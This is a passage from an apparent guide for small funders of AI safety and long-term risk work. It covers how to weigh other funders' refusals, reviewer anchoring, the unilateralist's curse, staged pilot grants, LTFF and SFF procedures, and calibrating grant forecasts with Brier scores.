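Larger funders probably often refuse the kinds of grants small funders make for reasons unrelated to merit. Many of these grants fall below larger funders' minimum sizes or outside their scope, and EA Funds says that institutions supporting established organisations can rarely reply within weeks. The departing lead of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that the practical constraints of the charity housing the fund had increasingly shaped what he was willing to consider. His team may also decline to fund a promising application themselves but recommend it to the Transformative AI Fund.

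Some funders draw conclusions without asking. Dawn Drescher, a co-founder of the funding platform AI Safety Impact Markets, had heard of funders reasoning that if a project fell within the LTFF's remit and the LTFF hadn't funded it, something was probably wrong with it. Funders who reason this way treat every refusal as informed, and may mistake a project the LTFF never saw for one it rejected. In the illustration, a single refusal with an even chance of being informed lowers B's value by only 0.21 units per dollar.

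Asking other funders also takes up their time. Austin, of Manifund, said in the discussion of Linch's post that Manifund had checked with the LTFF or Lightspeed on only two of its roughly 20 grants, mostly because it didn't want to bother them too much. He thought checks were worthwhile for grants above about $50,000 but took too much of grantmakers' time for smaller ones. Checking also delays the answer to the applicant, because the funder has to wait for the slowest reply. Funders who work in rounds can send one list of 40 names and ask for any serious concerns. A funder who takes applications all year could set a deadline of a few days and decide without a reply if none comes by then.

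A $50,000 grant to B is on Austin's borderline, but sending two messages takes little time compared with the ten hours the funder might spend testing B's plan. The messages are especially worth sending if B has already had two unexplained refusals, because the decision depends on whether both were informed.

### Judging first and asking afterwards

The funder should write down its own estimate before it asks anyone else, because other people's negative opinions are hard to ignore. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, ran experiments in two real competitions for medical research grants, with 369 evaluators and 97 projects. The evaluators scored proposals alone, then could revise their scores after seeing other reviewers' scores, which the researchers varied to be higher or lower. Evaluators lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised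 them after seeing higher ones. Their comments showed that seeing lower scores led them to look for more weaknesses.

A panel that shares its scores may therefore favour projects with the fewest faults over those with the best balance of strengths and weaknesses, which is a poor way to find another organisation like Eleos AI. This also suggests that funders will tend to give a refusal more weight than a recommendation from an equally good judge.

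Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Prior and Prejudice*, tested how knowing about an earlier rejection affects reviewers. They asked 133 novice reviewers, mostly graduate students at leading American universities, to review one of 19 machine-learning papers each. About half saw a note saying that NeurIPS, a major conference, had rejected the paper. Those reviewers scored the same papers 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than the other reviewers did (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). They marked down the papers' quality more than their originality, clarity or significance.

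Stelmakh and colleagues warn against applying this result to senior reviewers, though a small funder reading outside its own field may have more in common with the novices. Lowering a score after a rejection can be rational, since a rejection is some evidence, but the funder risks counting it twice. This happens if news of a refusal makes the funder read B's plan less generously, and the funder then also multiplies the odds by 50/90.

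Experts can also be swayed by other people's judgements. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which medical school faculty saw scores that supposedly came from other reviewers but were random. Nearly half of them changed their scores, almost always towards the random ones. If a funder changed its mind that way, its refusal would look like an independent judgement to the next funder but would contain no new information.

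### What funders should tell each other

Funders have several reasons not to publish their refusals. Linch mentions private information, the time needed to write up reasons, and the appearance of a powerful fund attacking an individual. Public refusals could also lead others to follow a highly subjective decision and discourage good people from applying.

One commenter replied that most of these objections apply equally to private conversations between funders. A rumour that only funders hear may do more damage than a public criticism, because the applicant can't answer it. The commenter thought funders should disclose serious misconduct publicly and otherwise mostly let each other make their own judgments. Someone who once failed to deliver on a small grant should be free to try again elsewhere, as in any other profession. Another commenter was uncomfortable with funders telling each other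 things they wouldn't tell the applicant.

Linch decides what to tell another funder by asking what that funder could find out alone. In Linch's view, funders shouldn't pass on that a proposal fell short of their bar, or their opinion of published work in a field the other funder knows. They also shouldn't repeat anything they heard in confidence, such as that a family tragedy had stopped someone from finishing a project. But Linch would share judgements of work that only the first funder has seen, conclusions from an investigation into someone's character, and an outside expert's view that a supposedly new idea is standard.

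The dispute is over sharing the expert's view. Another commenter wanted each funder to find its own expert. Linch doubted that other funders would have the time or skill, and expected some to miss important facts. Separate experts would catch each other's mistakes, but a donor with a few hours a week may not consult any expert. If a funder passed on the expert's reasons, or the expert's name with permission, the next funder could check the claim instead of copying it.

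The same goes for facts about the applicant. B can confirm, deny or explain a specific claim such as "We paid for a report in 2024 and never received it", but has no way to answer "We weren't impressed." If funders repeat that impression to one another, a single bad meeting can lead to five refusals. A funder who hears something damaging should ask where it came from and, if the source agrees, give B a chance to respond.

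Data protection limits what funders can share. By August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and one team at Open Philanthropy had been comparing notes fairly regularly for about a year, but the LTFF's lead said that legal and other sensitivities still made this hard for most applications. When the LTFF closed in 2026, it sent almost all its applications to Lightcone Commons, but only where applicants had given permission. A small funder can ask for the same permission on its own application form.

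### Projects that could do harm

A bad project can do harm as well as waste money. Austin suggested that a funder could accept many failures for the sake of a rare great success, which would make sense if failures only wasted money. Jeff Kaufman replied that an investor in start-ups can lose only what they put in, while a grant can fund work that does damage. It might support a campaigner who is combative and unconvincing, or a researcher who handles dangerous information badly.

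Austin agreed that the risk was real but didn't think it should weigh heavily, because his intuition was that the best projects are much better than the worst are bad. He imagined 100 projects, of which one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing. Funding them all would do 600 units of net good. If instead two did 1,000 units of good each and three did 1,000 units of harm each, funding them all would do 1,000 units of net harm, and careful selection would matter much more. His intuition may hold for most small grants, but a funder can often tell when a project is an exception, for example because it would publish a way to make a virus more dangerous.

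Other funders' refusals don't prevent the harm from a project like that if one funder says yes. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed situations in which any one of several well-meaning people can take an action that affects everyone. The most optimistic person decides whether it happens, so groups will take harmful actions too often even if nobody is selfish or biased. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

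In their model, each of *N* people estimates the action's value with an independent random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the true value is *V*, and *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is below *x*, then

chance that somebody goes ahead = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the action is harmful by exactly one standard deviation of those errors. One person acting alone would go ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. A new small funder with good intentions therefore makes a harmful project more likely to get funded, unless it takes account of the others' judgement.

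The virologist David Evans's recreation of the extinct horsepox virus, a close relative of smallpox, from genetic material ordered by mail may be a real case of the unilateralist's curse. Koblentz (2020), in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*, recalls the headlines this made in 2017. He also reports that Tonix Pharmaceuticals, the one company that funded the work, announced in 2020 that it had synthesised another relative of smallpox. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether Evans's work was a case of the curse. That depends on whether it did more harm than good, but one funder was enough for it to go ahead.

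Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, and describe three ways to do so. The first is to share their information and reasoning. The second is to set a higher threshold for acting, which works even if they never speak to each other. In one version of the model, the best threshold is 0.54 standard deviations above zero for two people and 1 standard deviation above zero for four. The third is to defer to the group, for instance by going ahead only if they think a majority of those able to act would agree.

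Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the obvious objection that many people we now admire acted against the views of their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of his colleagues with access to them presumably would not have. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up the paper's admission that history may not support its principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that some extra recklessness helped. For a small funder, the objection is a good reason to back unpopular ideas that could at worst waste its money. The objection is much weaker when a mistake would be irreversible and would harm people who had no say.

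Funders can also defer too much. The same paper points out that when any one person can block an action, the most pessimistic person decides, and good projects fail too often. A funder who dropped every project that someone found worrying would give every other funder a veto. It is better to ask several people who understand the danger. If most of them fear serious harm, that is a reason to decline, even if the funder isn't convinced.

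Suppose that B, after one informed refusal, also had a 5% chance of doing 40 units of harm per dollar. That would take 2 units off the project's value, and a grant to B would be worth −0.46 per dollar instead of 1.34, so the funder would do better to keep the money. Probabilities this small are very hard to estimate, so the funder should find out exactly what the other funder feared. If the details are too dangerous to share, a specialist whom both funders trust could review them and advise on whether the project should go ahead at all.

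## Deciding whether and how much to fund

By this stage the funder has a rough idea of how good A and B are, who else might pay for them and what other funders thought. A grant makes a difference only if the project is worth doing and also needs the money, so it would be a mistake to give each of these judgements points out of ten and add them up, as many grantmakers would.

### Why the funder should multiply

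The formula for value per dollar already contains a multiplication, which is easier to see if we rearrange it:

value per dollar = *b* + (1 − *p*)(*v* − *b*).

As before, *v* is the project's value per dollar, *p* the chance that another funder would pay, and *b* the value of each dollar released. Each dollar the funder gives yields *b* plus the project's advantage over *b* (*v* − *b*) multiplied by the chance that nobody else would pay (1 − *p*). Funding the project therefore adds little beyond *b* if its advantage is close to zero or another funder would almost certainly pay.

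A score sheet might instead give up to ten points for quality (one for each 10% chance that the project is good) and up to ten for need (one for each 10% chance that nobody else would pay for it). Project C is worthless, and no other funder would fund it. All the numbers are illustrative, and *b* is set to 0.5.

| Application | Quality points | Need points | Total points | Units per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
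| A | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1.02 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1.85 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

C ties with A because it gets all ten points for being a project no one else wants to fund. Giving quality more weight helps a little, but C still gets those ten points. A minimum quality score works better because it rules out C before the points are added. A funder who likes score sheets could also use a scale on which each extra point means twice as good, or twice as likely to need the money. Adding points on that scale is equivalent to multiplying a project's quality by the likelihood that it needs the money.

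Wu and Dworkin (2023), in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, make the related complaint that science funders' reviewers often judge a proposal's risk, uncertainty and potential value separately and in words, so nobody has to state how the three combine into a decision.

Multiplying can also compound errors. If two guesses could each be wrong by a factor of two, their product could be wrong by a factor of four. Stein-Perlman's team puts numbers on everything, but *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* warns that most people's rough calculations are often much worse than their intuition. Stein-Perlman suggests that they instead keep a list of projects they consider about equally good, decide how those compare with the funding bar, and compare each new application with the list. A funder who does this still has to judge quality and need separately, and reject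 anything that fails badly on either.

### A and B before and after the refusals

The next table compares the two applications. The last column shows how many units the funder would gain or lose by making the $50,000 grant instead of spending the money on work that just meets its funding bar.

| Application | Chance of being good | Chance of other money | Units per dollar | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
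| A, ignoring what refusals would reveal | 78% | 80% | 1.02 | +1,000 |
| A, allowing for what refusals would reveal | 78%, or 25% if all four other funders refuse | 80% | 0.60 | −20,000 |
| A, after all four have refused | 25% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| B, before anyone else has judged it | 50% | 10% | 1.85 | +42,500 |
| B, after one informed refusal | 36% | 10% | 1.34 | +17,000 |
| B, after two independent informed refusals | 24% | 10% | 0.90 | −5,000 |

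The funder should pass over A. If A is good, somebody else will probably pay for it, and if everyone else refuses, A is worth no more than the funder's next-best option. Because the funder doesn't want to pay for A even if nobody else will, this differs from the waiting game that leads funders to hide their plans from each other.

B falls just short of the bar after two informed refusals, but a 24% chance of a very good project is a lot to give up. The funder might do better to pay for some evidence before deciding.

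### Paying for a pilot first

In a *staged grant*, the funder makes a small first payment and pays the rest only if the project achieves agreed results. Suppose B could run a $10,000 pilot and would then need another $40,000 to complete the project. A good project is still worth 200,000 units if B completes it, and a pilot alone is worth nothing. For simplicity, these calculations ignore other funders, so the full grant returns 0.94 units per dollar instead of 0.90.

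If the pilot reveals perfectly whether B is good, the funder spends $10,000 for certain and has a 24% chance of spending another $40,000, or about $19,400 on average. It still funds B whenever B is good, so the expected value stays at 47,200 units for less than half the money.

Real pilots sometimes give the wrong result. Suppose that 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones pass. The funder then rejects a fifth of the good projects and fully funds a fifth of the bad ones.

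| Choice for B | Expected spending | Expected units | Units per dollar | Gain or loss against the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 at once | $50,000 | 47,200 | 0.94 | −2,800 |
| Perfect pilot, then $40,000 | $19,400 | 47,200 | 2.4 | +27,700 |
| Imperfect pilot, then $40,000 | $23,700 | 37,700 | 1.6 | +14,100 |

Even the imperfect pilot makes B a good grant. B has a 55% chance of being good if it passes the pilot, compared with 7% if it fails. When deciding on the second payment, the funder should ignore the $10,000 already spent and consider only what the remaining $40,000 would buy. Since a good project is worth 200,000 units, a 20% chance of success is enough to justify continuing.

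Staging every grant would be a mistake, though. If B's chance of being good were still 50%, as it was before the refusals, the imperfect pilot would return 2.7 units per dollar and the full grant only 2.0, yet both would gain exactly 50,000 units over the bar. The pilot saves money that could produce one unit per dollar elsewhere, but it also rejects some good projects that would produce far more. Above 50%, those losses outweigh the savings. With these numbers, the funder should decline B if its chance of being good is below about 13%, offer a pilot between 13% and 50%, and pay in full above 50%.

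The agreement should specify what would count as passing, who will judge it and when the second payment would arrive. "Good progress" is too vague a test. If B plans to build a database of laboratory accidents, the pilot might cover 50 incidents, and someone who works on laboratory safety could check ten of them against the original reports.

### When a pilot is the wrong offer

Some projects, such as conferences and court cases, are of no use unless they are completed. Others can be funded in stages, but the first stage doesn't show whether the rest will succeed. The first three months of a four-year research project, for example, may produce only a reading list, whether the idea is good or bad. In both cases, the funder has to decide on the whole grant or pay for something smaller that is useful by itself.

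Staging also works badly for applicants who need security. Someone with a permanent job, a family or a visa that depends on an employer may not be able to quit for $10,000 and the possibility of more. Suppose half of the good applicants would turn down the pilot for this reason, while all the bad ones would accept. The expected gain from offering the imperfect pilot to someone like B would then fall from 14,100 units to fewer than 200. The funder could pay for evening work instead, or promise a few months' pay if the project stops after the pilot. If neither is possible, it should either offer the whole grant or reject the application.

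Short deadlines may also discourage the most ambitious work. According to Wang, the clearest evidence that a funding rule can make exceptional research more frequent comes from a scheme that tolerated failure over a long period. A pilot should therefore test whether B can do the work and notice problems, without requiring early success from a project that may need years.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a different kind of first payment, called a Speculation Grant. People whom Jaan Tallinn or an SFF adviser trusts can approve one, and most organisations receive the money within a month, whereas the main round takes six to eight months. An applicant needs a Speculation Grant to be sure of consideration in the main round, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one, according to SFF.

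The first payment can be much smaller than the total recommendation. In 2025, the biosecurity group SecureBio got a Speculation Grant of $20,000 and a total recommendation of $754,000. The first payment can also be too large. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that the Center for AI Safety had already received about $434,000 when the evaluators settled on $289,000. SFF overshot its final recommendations by $590,000 in total, a small cost for getting money to applicants months earlier in a $34 million round.

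These grants are mainly a quick screening plus bridge funding until the next decision. Unlike in B's pilot, that decision doesn't depend on what the applicant did with the first payment. A small funder could offer the same kind of bridge funding to an applicant who is waiting for a larger fund to decide.

### How the Long-Term Future Fund drew its line

The LTFF, now closed, left an unusually detailed record of how a fund with many small applications makes decisions. One manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average score was above a threshold.

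That threshold depended on how much money the fund had. The fund raised it from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022, and to 2.9 by August 2023, because applications had improved while donations had fallen. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* describes what the fund would support at different budgets, using invented grants that its managers put together from real applications. Each row below gives examples of the grants the fund would add if it had that row's budget to spend over six months.

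| Six-month budget | Examples of what the fund would add |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | A year for a highly recommended computer scientist to look for new ways AI models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | Four months for a physics student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
| $5 million | A Spanish translation of a blog series about AI and the future ($15,000) |
| $7.5 million | A year of more theoretical research for someone whose earlier grant had produced little ($85,000) |
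| $10 million | A conference trip to present a paper the managers didn't think very useful ($2,000) |

In August 2023 the threshold lay between the $1 million and $5 million rows, so new donations would have paid for projects like the translation rather than for the computer scientist in the first row.

Linch described a typical applicant near the funding threshold as a student or recent graduate of a prestigious university who wants six to twelve months of funding for a project that excites a well-known mentor but not the fund's managers. The applicant seems able and interested in the field, but not exceptional. Linch thought the median application of this kind would have narrowly passed before November 2022 and narrowly failed at the next threshold. The same proposal could have been funded in 2022 and refused in 2023, so a near miss reflects the fund's budget as much as the project.

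The fund warned that its scores were precise only near the threshold. Managers were mostly estimating whether an application would pass, so they put little effort into separating a 4 from a 5. Such scores are fine for a yes-or-no decision, but a project that scores 4 isn't necessarily twice as good as one that scores 2. A small funder deciding how much to give, or choosing between two strong projects, also needs an estimate of each project's value.

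By November 2024, applications near the funding cutoff looked stronger on paper. The Long-Term Future Fund published another fictionalised list that month, this time of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected in the previous six months. Most of the invented applicants had publications, and several had built up organisations. The grants ranged from $6,000 to $175,000. The smallest would pay someone with an industry job to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable computer programs. Another would give $105,000 to an expert who had already advised companies and government agencies on screening DNA orders.

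The fund didn't reveal which cases it had accepted, and readers would struggle to guess. But the two lists are useful as reference points of the kind Stein-Perlman recommends. A funder could decide which of the listed grants it would have made, then ask whether B looks better or worse than those.

### Deciding how much with SFF's curves

SFF's procedure deals directly with grant size by having each recommender draw a curve for each application instead of giving it a single score. The curve shows how much good the next dollar would do after the applicant has received a given amount. In the 2021 version of the software, a recommender set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bent in between.

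The software then simulates handing out the budget, $1,000 at a time. The recommenders take turns, and each gives the next $1,000 to the application with the highest value at that point on the recommender's own curves. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each directs.

A funder working alone can do the same on paper. Suppose one project's first dollar is worth 4 units, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $80,000. Another project starts at 3 units and reaches zero at $60,000. With $50,000 to spend, the best split is $35,000 for the first and $15,000 for the second, because the next dollar is then worth 2.25 units to either project. A funder with more money should keep giving until the next dollar is worth only one unit, when the first project has $60,000 and the second has $40,000. It should keep anything beyond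 that, even though each applicant could find some use for another $20,000.

To draw such a curve, the funder needs to ask what the applicant would do with half the money and with twice as much. The curve often has a step instead of a smooth slope. If B needs $30,000 to hire a programmer for six months, $20,000 may achieve almost nothing.

SFF's recommenders discuss the applications and revise their curves, but they don't have to agree. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, received recommendations of $1,607,000. Of this, $1,561,000 came from the three recommenders on a track concerned with freedom, and only $46,000 from the six on the main track. A project with one or two enthusiastic supporters can therefore receive a large recommendation.

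To balance this, SFF also simulated an extra recommender by averaging everyone's curves. This "Synthetic Mean Recommender" directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total, and its allocations differed from those of the other recommenders. It accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, a safety research group, while the six main-track recommenders accounted for $63,000.

The total is also flexible. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had expected to distribute $10 million to $20 million in its 2025 round and ended up recommending $34.33 million. If SFF's budget grows when it receives good applications, a small funder who pays for one of them may not free up money for another. In that case, *b* would be lower than under a fixed budget.

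The Survival and Flourishing Fund made its list of further funding opportunities by continuing along these curves, simulating what its recommenders would have done with another $5 million and another $15 million. In the $5 million simulation, SecureBio would have received $780,000 more and Non-Trivial Ventures $20,000 more. A small funder can use this as a list of runners-up, after checking that each group still needs the money a year later.

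### Golden tickets and runners-up

Funders that average reviewers' scores may reject a project that one reviewer loves and the others don't understand. Some funders therefore use a *golden ticket*, which lets a single reviewer approve a proposal that the panel would turn down. The Villum Foundation in Denmark has given each reviewer one such vote in its Villum Experiment programme since 2017. The US National Science Foundation proposed trials of golden tickets in its budget request for the 2027 financial year.

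The case for golden tickets assumes that a lone supporter knows something the average doesn't reflect, but that supporter may have made a large error. Suppose four reviewers give one proposal 9, 5, 5 and 5, and another proposal four 6s. Both average 6. The first proposal is better if the 9 reflects real insight, but if it reflects luck, there is no reason to prefer either.

Wang tested this on the rejected conference papers described earlier by comparing ways to accept a few more of them, from 1% to 10% of the number already accepted. To imitate a golden ticket, Wang ranked the papers by the gap between their highest and second-highest scores, adjusting for average score and number of reviewers.

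| Rule for choosing the extra 10% | Citation rank compared with a lottery, in percentile points |
|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 |
| Most disagreement among reviewers | +1.9 (may be chance) |
| One reviewer far above the rest | −1.1 (may be chance) |

The advantage of choosing by average score grew as places became scarcer, reaching 10.7 points when there were places for only 1% of papers. Choosing by highest single score did well mostly because papers with one high score tend to have high averages. Wang also paired papers from the same year with the same average score, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who scored it above the acceptance line. Across 698 pairs, the papers with such a reviewer ranked 0.17 points higher, which is no clear difference.

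Nobody in this study used an actual golden ticket. A reviewer who can make only one exception may save it for a proposal they have special knowledge about, and scores can't capture that. The study also measured average citations, whereas supporters of golden tickets hope for a rare breakthrough. A rule that does no better than a lottery on average could still find more of the very best papers.

Wang describes some contrary evidence from ARPA-E, a US agency for energy research. Programme directors there choose projects without a panel and tend to favour proposals on which reviewers disagree. An earlier study found no significant harm to the projects' short-term performance.

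A small funder that backs B after two refusals is using a golden ticket. Unless it knows something the other funders don't, Wang's results suggest that a project another funder nearly funded would be a better choice. The funder should still multiply each project's quality by the difference the grant would make, because well-known runners-up are also more likely to get funded elsewhere.

### How many failures to accept

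Grantmakers disagree about how bad it is to fund weak projects. One of the LTFF's managers argued against funding people on talent alone, because much of a grant's effect comes through its influence on the surrounding field. The manager thought that low-quality work dilutes a young field and attracts more low-quality work, while capable outsiders see this work, decide the people involved are amateurs, and go elsewhere. The manager's extreme example was cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them, which mainstream scientists came to view very sceptically. The manager doubted that the fund's weaker grants could do that much damage, but expected them to affect who joined the field.

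The other person in that exchange thought poor work would mostly be forgotten. They pointed out that academics often fail to recognise important papers for years, even when they can read the finished work, and that peer reviewers have rejected research that later won Nobel Prizes. A small group of managers judging plans in a hurry would presumably do worse. This person preferred to fund anyone above a certain level of talent and let the field judge which work was good.

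Austin of Manifund thought funding long-term risk work was more like investing in very young companies than admitting students to Harvard. A university should avoid bad admissions because its reputation and its students' experience depend on the average quality of each class. An early investor can accept 99 failures for one company that grows a thousandfold, and loses most by missing that company. Austin mentioned his own prediction market, Manifold, which looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied to ACX Grants and which other backers turned down.

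The argument depends on how much better the best projects are than the ordinary good ones, not on Manifold, which is a single case chosen by its founder. If 99 out of 100 grants of $50,000 fail, the remaining project must produce 5 million units, or 100 per dollar, for the whole set to reach the bar of one unit per dollar. If each success produces 4 units per dollar, the figure used so far for a good project, one grant in four must succeed.

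A small chance that B's project turns out exceptionally valuable can change the decision about B. Suppose one good project in ten turned out ten times as valuable as the rest. Good projects would then be worth 7.6 units per dollar on average, and the full grant to B after two refusals would return 1.8 instead of 0.94. So the funder should ask how B's project could become that valuable. The answer is obvious for a screening method that every DNA company might adopt, but probably not for a one-off workshop for 20 people.

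The comparison with investors is also imperfect. An investor gets a share of the profits from a success and can use it to pay for more attempts, while a funder gets no money back. Investors also find out which companies are growing, and other investors then put more money into them. Austin acknowledged that grantmakers find it much harder to measure impact. If nobody can recognise the exceptional project, it may stay small, and the money spent on the 99 failures will have achieved very little.

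The argument about dilution holds only if outsiders notice the failures, can't tell them from the field's better work, and change what they do as a result. That seems plausible for a badly run fellowship or a sloppy report that journalists quote, but much less so for a weekend programming project that nobody publishes.

After one informed refusal, B has a 64% chance of failing and is worth 1.43 units per dollar if we ignore other funders. Dilution would bring it below the bar only if each failure did at least two-thirds of a unit of harm per dollar spent. For a $50,000 project, that is about 33,000 units, enough to cancel the good done by $33,000 of ordinary grants.

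For most small research grants, that seems too high, so accepting many failures is reasonable. A funder should be more selective about projects that represent the field in public or put their participants in close contact. Harmful projects still need the checks described earlier, however many ordinary failures the funder can tolerate.

### How long to investigate

The value of investigating a project depends on how much the answer could improve the funding decision. Suppose two $50,000 projects each have an expected value of one unit per dollar. The first is worth either 0.9 or 1.1 units per dollar, and the second either 4 or −2, with equal chances. Perfect information about the first would gain the funder an average of 2,500 units, which would justify at most 25 hours of work at $100 an hour. For the second, the average gain would be 75,000 units, which would justify up to 750 hours.

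Most borderline applications resemble the first project, which is why Linch advises against agonising over them. *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* adds that this advice also assumes that grantmakers are very busy, that the best grants are much better than the borderline ones, and that the time saved has a better use, such as persuading promising people to apply. The last assumption may not hold for some part-time donors. A donor who enjoys reading applications on Sunday afternoons and would otherwise watch television gives up very little by spending a few extra hours on a borderline grant.

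Stein-Perlman calculates that moving $1 million from an ordinary use to a project ten times as good as the bar produces a gain worth $9 million spent at the bar. Correctly deciding whether to fund a $1 million project that is 0.5 or 1.5 times as good as the bar gains only $500,000. This comparison suggests that funders who can use the time better should spend less of it sorting applications and more of it working out which projects ought to exist and getting people to start them. Stein-Perlman thinks most great ideas come from a grantmaker's network rather than from the grantmaker thinking alone.

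This assumes that a funder can find projects ten times better than the bar, and Stein-Perlman says many of the post's claims come from reasoning, not experience. A donor with few contacts might search for months without finding such a project. But even a much smaller success would be worthwhile. Funding a $50,000 project worth 3 units per dollar gains 100,000 units, four times as much as a correct decision about a project of the same size worth 1.5 or 0.5 units per dollar.

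Stein-Perlman also defends quick decisions in areas where nobody has time to examine every project. A funder that supports only projects it has investigated thoroughly will miss some excellent ones, and should worry about that as much as about wasting money. But if a project could do serious harm, the funder should either investigate it properly or decline it.

For example, someone with 50 hours and 200 applications could spend five minutes on each, or about 17 hours in total. They could then spend an hour on each of the ten most interesting, which is enough for the short tests and messages to other funders. Two applications that might be either excellent or harmful could get eight hours each, and the last seven hours could go to asking well-informed friends what work nobody has applied to do. If two borderline projects still look equal, tossing a coin is a reasonable way to choose. The Health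 Research Council of New Zealand awards one type of grant by ballot among applications that have passed peer review, and its applicants favour this by about two to one, according to Wang.

Some people think the field's funders are already too informal. In 2025 a critic who had run grant competitions for homelessness services for five years, and later led an AI policy group, argued that traditional foundations choose individual grants better than AI safety funders do, even if they choose worse causes. Almost none of the staff at five AI safety funders seemed to have worked as grantmakers elsewhere. The critic wanted funders to publish criteria with points attached, use independent judges and explain their decisions. Applicants to the homelessness programmes knew, for example, that they could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as they had promised. By contrast, the critic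 had never learned what the AI policy group's funders expected it to achieve.

The critic compared procedures, not results, so it remains unclear whether traditional foundations pick better grants. Formal review panels in science have had trouble ranking strong applications despite using written criteria. The critic also recognised that a funder of long-term risk work has no number comparable to a housing programme's count of apartments. Without one, it is hard to know how many points anything should earn, and if points are added up, a worthless project could still get credit for needing money.

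Written criteria are still useful because they make it harder to fund people merely for being pleasant or familiar. The critic wanted funders to explain any departure from the points, not to follow them mechanically. A small funder can do this on one page for each serious application by writing down the chance that the project is good, what a success would be worth, the chance that someone else would pay, and the worst harm the project could do. If the funder wants to support B although the estimates fall short of the bar, it should add a sentence explaining what the estimates leave out.

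## Checking afterwards whether the judgements were right

If the funder keeps its page of estimates for each application, it can compare them a year or two later with what happened. Otherwise it will have to rely on memory, and people can easily believe they always had doubts about a project that failed.

### What to write down at the time

To the estimates already on that page, the funder should add how much the presentation changed its view and what result would count as success. It should do this for every serious application, including the ones it rejects. Suppose it has turned down A and offered B a $10,000 pilot after two informed refusals. Using the invented numbers from earlier, its record would look like this:

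| | A (declined) | B (offered a pilot) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being good | 78% | 24% |
| The same chance, ignoring presentation | 67% | 38% |
| Chance that someone else pays within a year | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of passing the pilot | none offered | 34% |

The second row lets the funder check later whether it gave presentation the right weight. If projects like B turn out well about 38% of the time, the funder has been marking them down without good reason.

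The funder also has to define success before it knows the result. One Astral Codex Ten (ACX) grant supported a campaign for a new voting method in Seattle. The city council put a rival reform on the same ballot, and the rival narrowly won. In *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, published in 2025, the organiser couldn't say whether this counted as a success. A forecast such as "60% chance that Seattle adopts approval voting by the end of 2022" would at least have had a clear answer.

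Checkable forecasts are harder to write for research, but a funder can forecast somebody's opinion of it. One forecast at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. It helps to choose the expert in advance.

Forecasts also need realistic dates. GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, reviewed its forecasts in *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) and found that its researchers and grantees were often too optimistic about timelines. It couldn't resolve some forecasts on time because they were about analyses that GiveWell itself hadn't finished. A small funder could set two dates, one for when the applicant expects a result and another a year later.

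### Scoring the forecasts

The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so for *n* forecasts

Brier score = (1/*n*) × sum of (forecast − outcome)².

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Here are three invented grants:

| Grant | Forecast of success | Outcome | Squared gap |
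|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | Succeeded (1) | 0.01 |
| Second | 60% | Failed (0) | 0.36 |
| Third | 20% | Failed (0) | 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.41, so the Brier score is about 0.14. If the first grant had failed too, its squared gap would have been 0.81 and the Brier score would have been 0.40, much worse than the score from always forecasting 50%. With only three grants, one surprise can make a good forecaster look bad.

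Funders should also compare their score with what they would get by forecasting the average success rate for every grant. If one grant in ten succeeds, a funder who forecasts 10% every time will score 0.09 without being able to tell any project from another. In general, if the average success rate is *r*, this baseline is *r*(1 − *r*), and a funder has to score below it to show any skill at choosing.

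Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, applied this test to Open Philanthropy. Its grantmakers made 2,850 forecasts about their grants and scored 743 of the 1,345 that were ready to be scored. About half of the scored forecasts came true, so forecasting that base rate every time would have given a Brier score of about 0.25. The grantmakers scored 0.217 (lower is better).

Most of their forecasts were well *calibrated*, which means that events they called 30% likely happened about 30% of the time. They were weaker at *resolution*, or giving different chances to events that happened and events that didn't. The Brier score combines the two:

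Brier score = *r*(1 − *r*) + miscalibration − resolution.

Resolution improved the grantmakers' score by 0.037, out of a possible 0.25. Miscalibration accounted for only about 0.004. One of Prieto's colleagues suspected that resolution was low because most forecasts took seconds or minutes, and telling likely events from unlikely ones requires research.

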